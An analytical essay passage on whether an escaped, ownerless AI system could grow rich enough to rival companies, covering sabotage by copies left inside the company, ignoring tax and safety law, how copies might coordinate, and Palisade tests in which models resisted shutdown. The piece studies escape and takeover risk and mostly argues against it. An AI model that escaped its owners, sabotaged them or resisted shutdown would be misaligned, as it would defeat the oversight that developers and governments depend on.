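In replies to the essay, Donald Hobson and Daniel Kokotajlo argue that comparing resources is the wrong way to predict who would win. Hobson argues that a company can own something on paper while someone else gets the use of it, and that a much poorer opponent can sabotage a rich one. If so, Alice would not have to build up its wealth slowly by reinvesting.

Kokotajlo compares Alice to Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who came from the same small part of the world within a generation and defeated far larger societies. He argues that one such conqueror might have been lucky, but three suggest that a small force with the right advantages can overcome an enormous gap in resources. He adds that the copies of Alice still inside Alpha might quietly work against the company, and that the escaped copy would not have to obey the law. Alpha,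 however, could ask the government for help.

The argument is strongest for an AI system far more capable than its opponents. A near-term AGI would face opponents with equally good models, including Alpha's own copies if Alpha could still trust them. Cortés is also a weaker precedent for a lone system than he seems, because he fought alongside many thousands of local allies.

Illegal income might raise an AI system's return for a time, but it would give governments, banks and other companies a strong reason to stop the system.

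### Competing without an owner

An AI system without an owner could survive for years and still be poor. Even some researchers who think such systems would be hard to shut down completely doubt that they could hold 5 percent of the world's AI chips.

The main reason to doubt that an ownerless AI system could accumulate wealth quickly is that companies can legally run the same kind of agent. If AI work sells for much more than the computing it uses, companies will rent more computing and offer more work. That lowers the price of the work, raises the price of computing, or both, until little profit is left. An ownerless system with higher costs would then lose money. If its competitors earned $1.05 per dollar spent on computing and it paid 10 percent more for the same computing, it would earn about 95 cents per dollar.

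Its costs would probably be higher. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that AI agents cannot own property, sign binding contracts or establish a reputation without a human sponsor. Some can control cryptocurrency, since that requires only a secret key, but many suppliers and customers will not want to deal with a business they cannot identify. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that governments could register AI agents or even let them sue and be sued in their own names, as companies can. Either change would reduce the disadvantage, but registration would also make the agents easier to tax and regulate.

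An ownerless system might save money by ignoring taxes and safety rules. The tax saving would be small where competition had already reduced profits. American companies pay 21 percent federal tax on profits, so avoiding it would save about 1 cent on a margin of 5 cents, far less than the extra 10 cents in the example. Skipping safety checks could save more in heavily regulated work, but customers there often need a licensed supplier.

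The system would also have to keep up with better models. If prices fell by a factor of three each year, in line with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the gains from better algorithms, a system that started at $1.50 and never improved would earn $1.37 in its second month and $1.04 in its fifth. It would roughly triple its money, then start losing it in the sixth month. It could switch to a newer open-weight model, but anyone else could then sell the same service.

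Alexey Turchin's *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an AI system in hiding could not easily avoid attention, improve itself and gather resources at the same time, because each task gets in the way of the others. A large training run or a large fortune would make it easier to find. Turchin concludes that such a system is "just another AI startup with additional burdens". One reader objected that several real AI start-ups have trained models without revealing any details. Turchin replied that the companies renting them data centres presumably know who their customers are.

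Losing copies would slow growth further. If others shut down a share s of the system's copies each month and seize the money those copies hold, the system's wealth is multiplied by R × (1 − s) each month instead of R. If R is 1.05, losing 5 percent of copies a month is enough to stop all growth. If R is 1.50, the system could lose up to a third of its copies each month before its wealth started to shrink.

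Qu and colleagues reply that an ownerless system could survive on a few kinds of well-paid work, without making money everywhere or all the time, and that falling computing costs might make more kinds profitable. They argue that control by governments and cloud companies would make such systems rarer but could not rule them out. This is a reasonable case that such a system could survive, but a few profitable niches would not make it rich, because each has a limited number of customers.

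Acquiring a large share of the world's computing would be much harder. As a rough comparison, the four big American technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before. A system that spent $1 million a month would spend about $1 on computing for every $60,000 they invested. If each dollar returned $1.05 a month later, the system's spending would grow by about 80 percent a year, so its share would hardly change if the companies' investment kept growing at the same pace. At $1.50, its spending could reach 5 percent of theirs in about 22 months, but only if nothing reduced its return.

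An ownerless system would have a better chance if governments reacted slowly because the first such systems did little harm. It would also have a better chance if legitimate developers slowed down or stopped for safety reasons, since it could use that time to catch up.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, has already become rich, at least on paper. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 BBC article that called it a crypto millionaire. They note that most such agents rely on a single source of income, usually the launch of a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency whose appeal comes mainly from jokes and publicity. A famous chatbot may make a fortune this way once, but it can't use the money to buy more fame as reliably as a company can buy more chips.

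Turchin expects that an AI system that wanted power would do better by appearing loyal to the owner of a large AI company than by escaping. The owner would supply computing power, bank accounts and legal protection, which an escaped system lacks. But any money the system made would belong to the owner, and the system would have only as much influence over it as the owner allowed.

### One competitor or millions?

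Many copies of an AI model can run at once, each working for a different customer, so it isn't obvious whether "a single AI system" is one competitor or many.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* treats all the copies of an AI as one side. He assumes that a company develops human-level AI around 2036, and estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. These copies could earn money, rent more hardware and run more copies, until their combined economy was as large as the human one. The estimate relies on far more computing power than exists today. All the world's computers together match at most about 100,000 human brains, according to figures Restrepo cites.

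Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the copies coordinate. Copies that didn't coordinate would compete for the same work. If a million firms each ran one copy as a translator, they would bid the price of a job down toward its $10 cost. A single owner of every copy could keep charging just under $30 if nobody else had a similar model.

Who owns the income matters just as much. Suppose a million copies each earn a profit of $1,000 a month. If they all pay into one account, its holder receives $12 billion a year. If each copy belongs to a different firm, each firm receives $12,000 a year. The model may do an enormous amount of the world's work in both cases, but in the second case nobody gets rich from it, and the AI system itself owns nothing.

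| Who owns the income | Copies pursue separate aims | Copies act together |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms | Many competitors | Many firms on paper, but their AI systems could favour one another |
| One company | One company whose parts may work against each other | One large competitor |
| The copies themselves | Many small competitors | One AI actor that could grow rich |

The person who does a job is often also the one who makes the decisions and gets paid. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) points out that designers of AI agents can assign identity, memory, authority, ownership and the right to payment separately. For example, one copy of an AI could do a job using another copy's memories while a third party collected the fee.

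Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the income of an agent that makes copies of itself. Each copy can have its own wallet and keep everything it earns, all the copies can share one wallet with the developer, or each copy can have its own wallet and pay the developer a tax on its surplus. With 1,000 copies earning $100 a month each, the first arrangement produces 1,000 very small businesses, and the second produces one pool that grows by $100,000 a month. Under the third, a 20 percent tax on the whole surplus would give the developer $20,000 a month. They expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first because these give developers a reason to build such agents.

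Outsiders may not be able to tell which arrangement they are dealing with. A company has to register a subsidiary, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent can create copies without any registration or record of their authority. As a result, 50 sellers that appear independent could all be copies of one agent.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose counting AI agents by their goals instead of by their hardware or software. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty's behaviour, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is equally happy when either succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame or hand Betty all her money, so the law has to treat them as one.

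Copies of an AI system will undercut one another if each tries to earn the most for its own customer, but not if they care only about their combined wealth. In that case, a copy with spare money will give it to whichever copy can use it best.

Copies of existing models have competed with one another and have also acted in ways that seem cooperative. In Project Deal, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 haggled with one another on behalf of different employees. In the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4 kept prices high, but this doesn't show a common goal, since each could gain by avoiding a price war. Arbel and colleagues also cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when told that no other copy existed. This suggests that they may place some value on the survival of their copies, but the effect was fairly small, and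 a model that cares whether its copies survive might still not share money with them.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AI systems and owned by people. It could hold money and computing power, and every contract it made would need its digital certificate. The AI managers would have good reason to share control only with AI systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Over time, each surviving A-corp should therefore behave like a single competitor, however many copies worked inside it. The AI system would only manage the wealth, though, which would legally belong to the human owners.

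Even a system that owned its wealth outright might not remain the same system long enough to benefit from it. A system earning $1.05 per dollar of computing would take almost 12 years to make its first billion dollars. New models have recently taken the lead about every seven weeks, so the system would have to replace its own model many times to stay competitive. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank, leaving it unclear whether it is still the same ship. Each new model might have different goals, and the old one would have to decide whether to hand over the money. A human-owned company avoids this problem because it keeps its bank account when it changes models.
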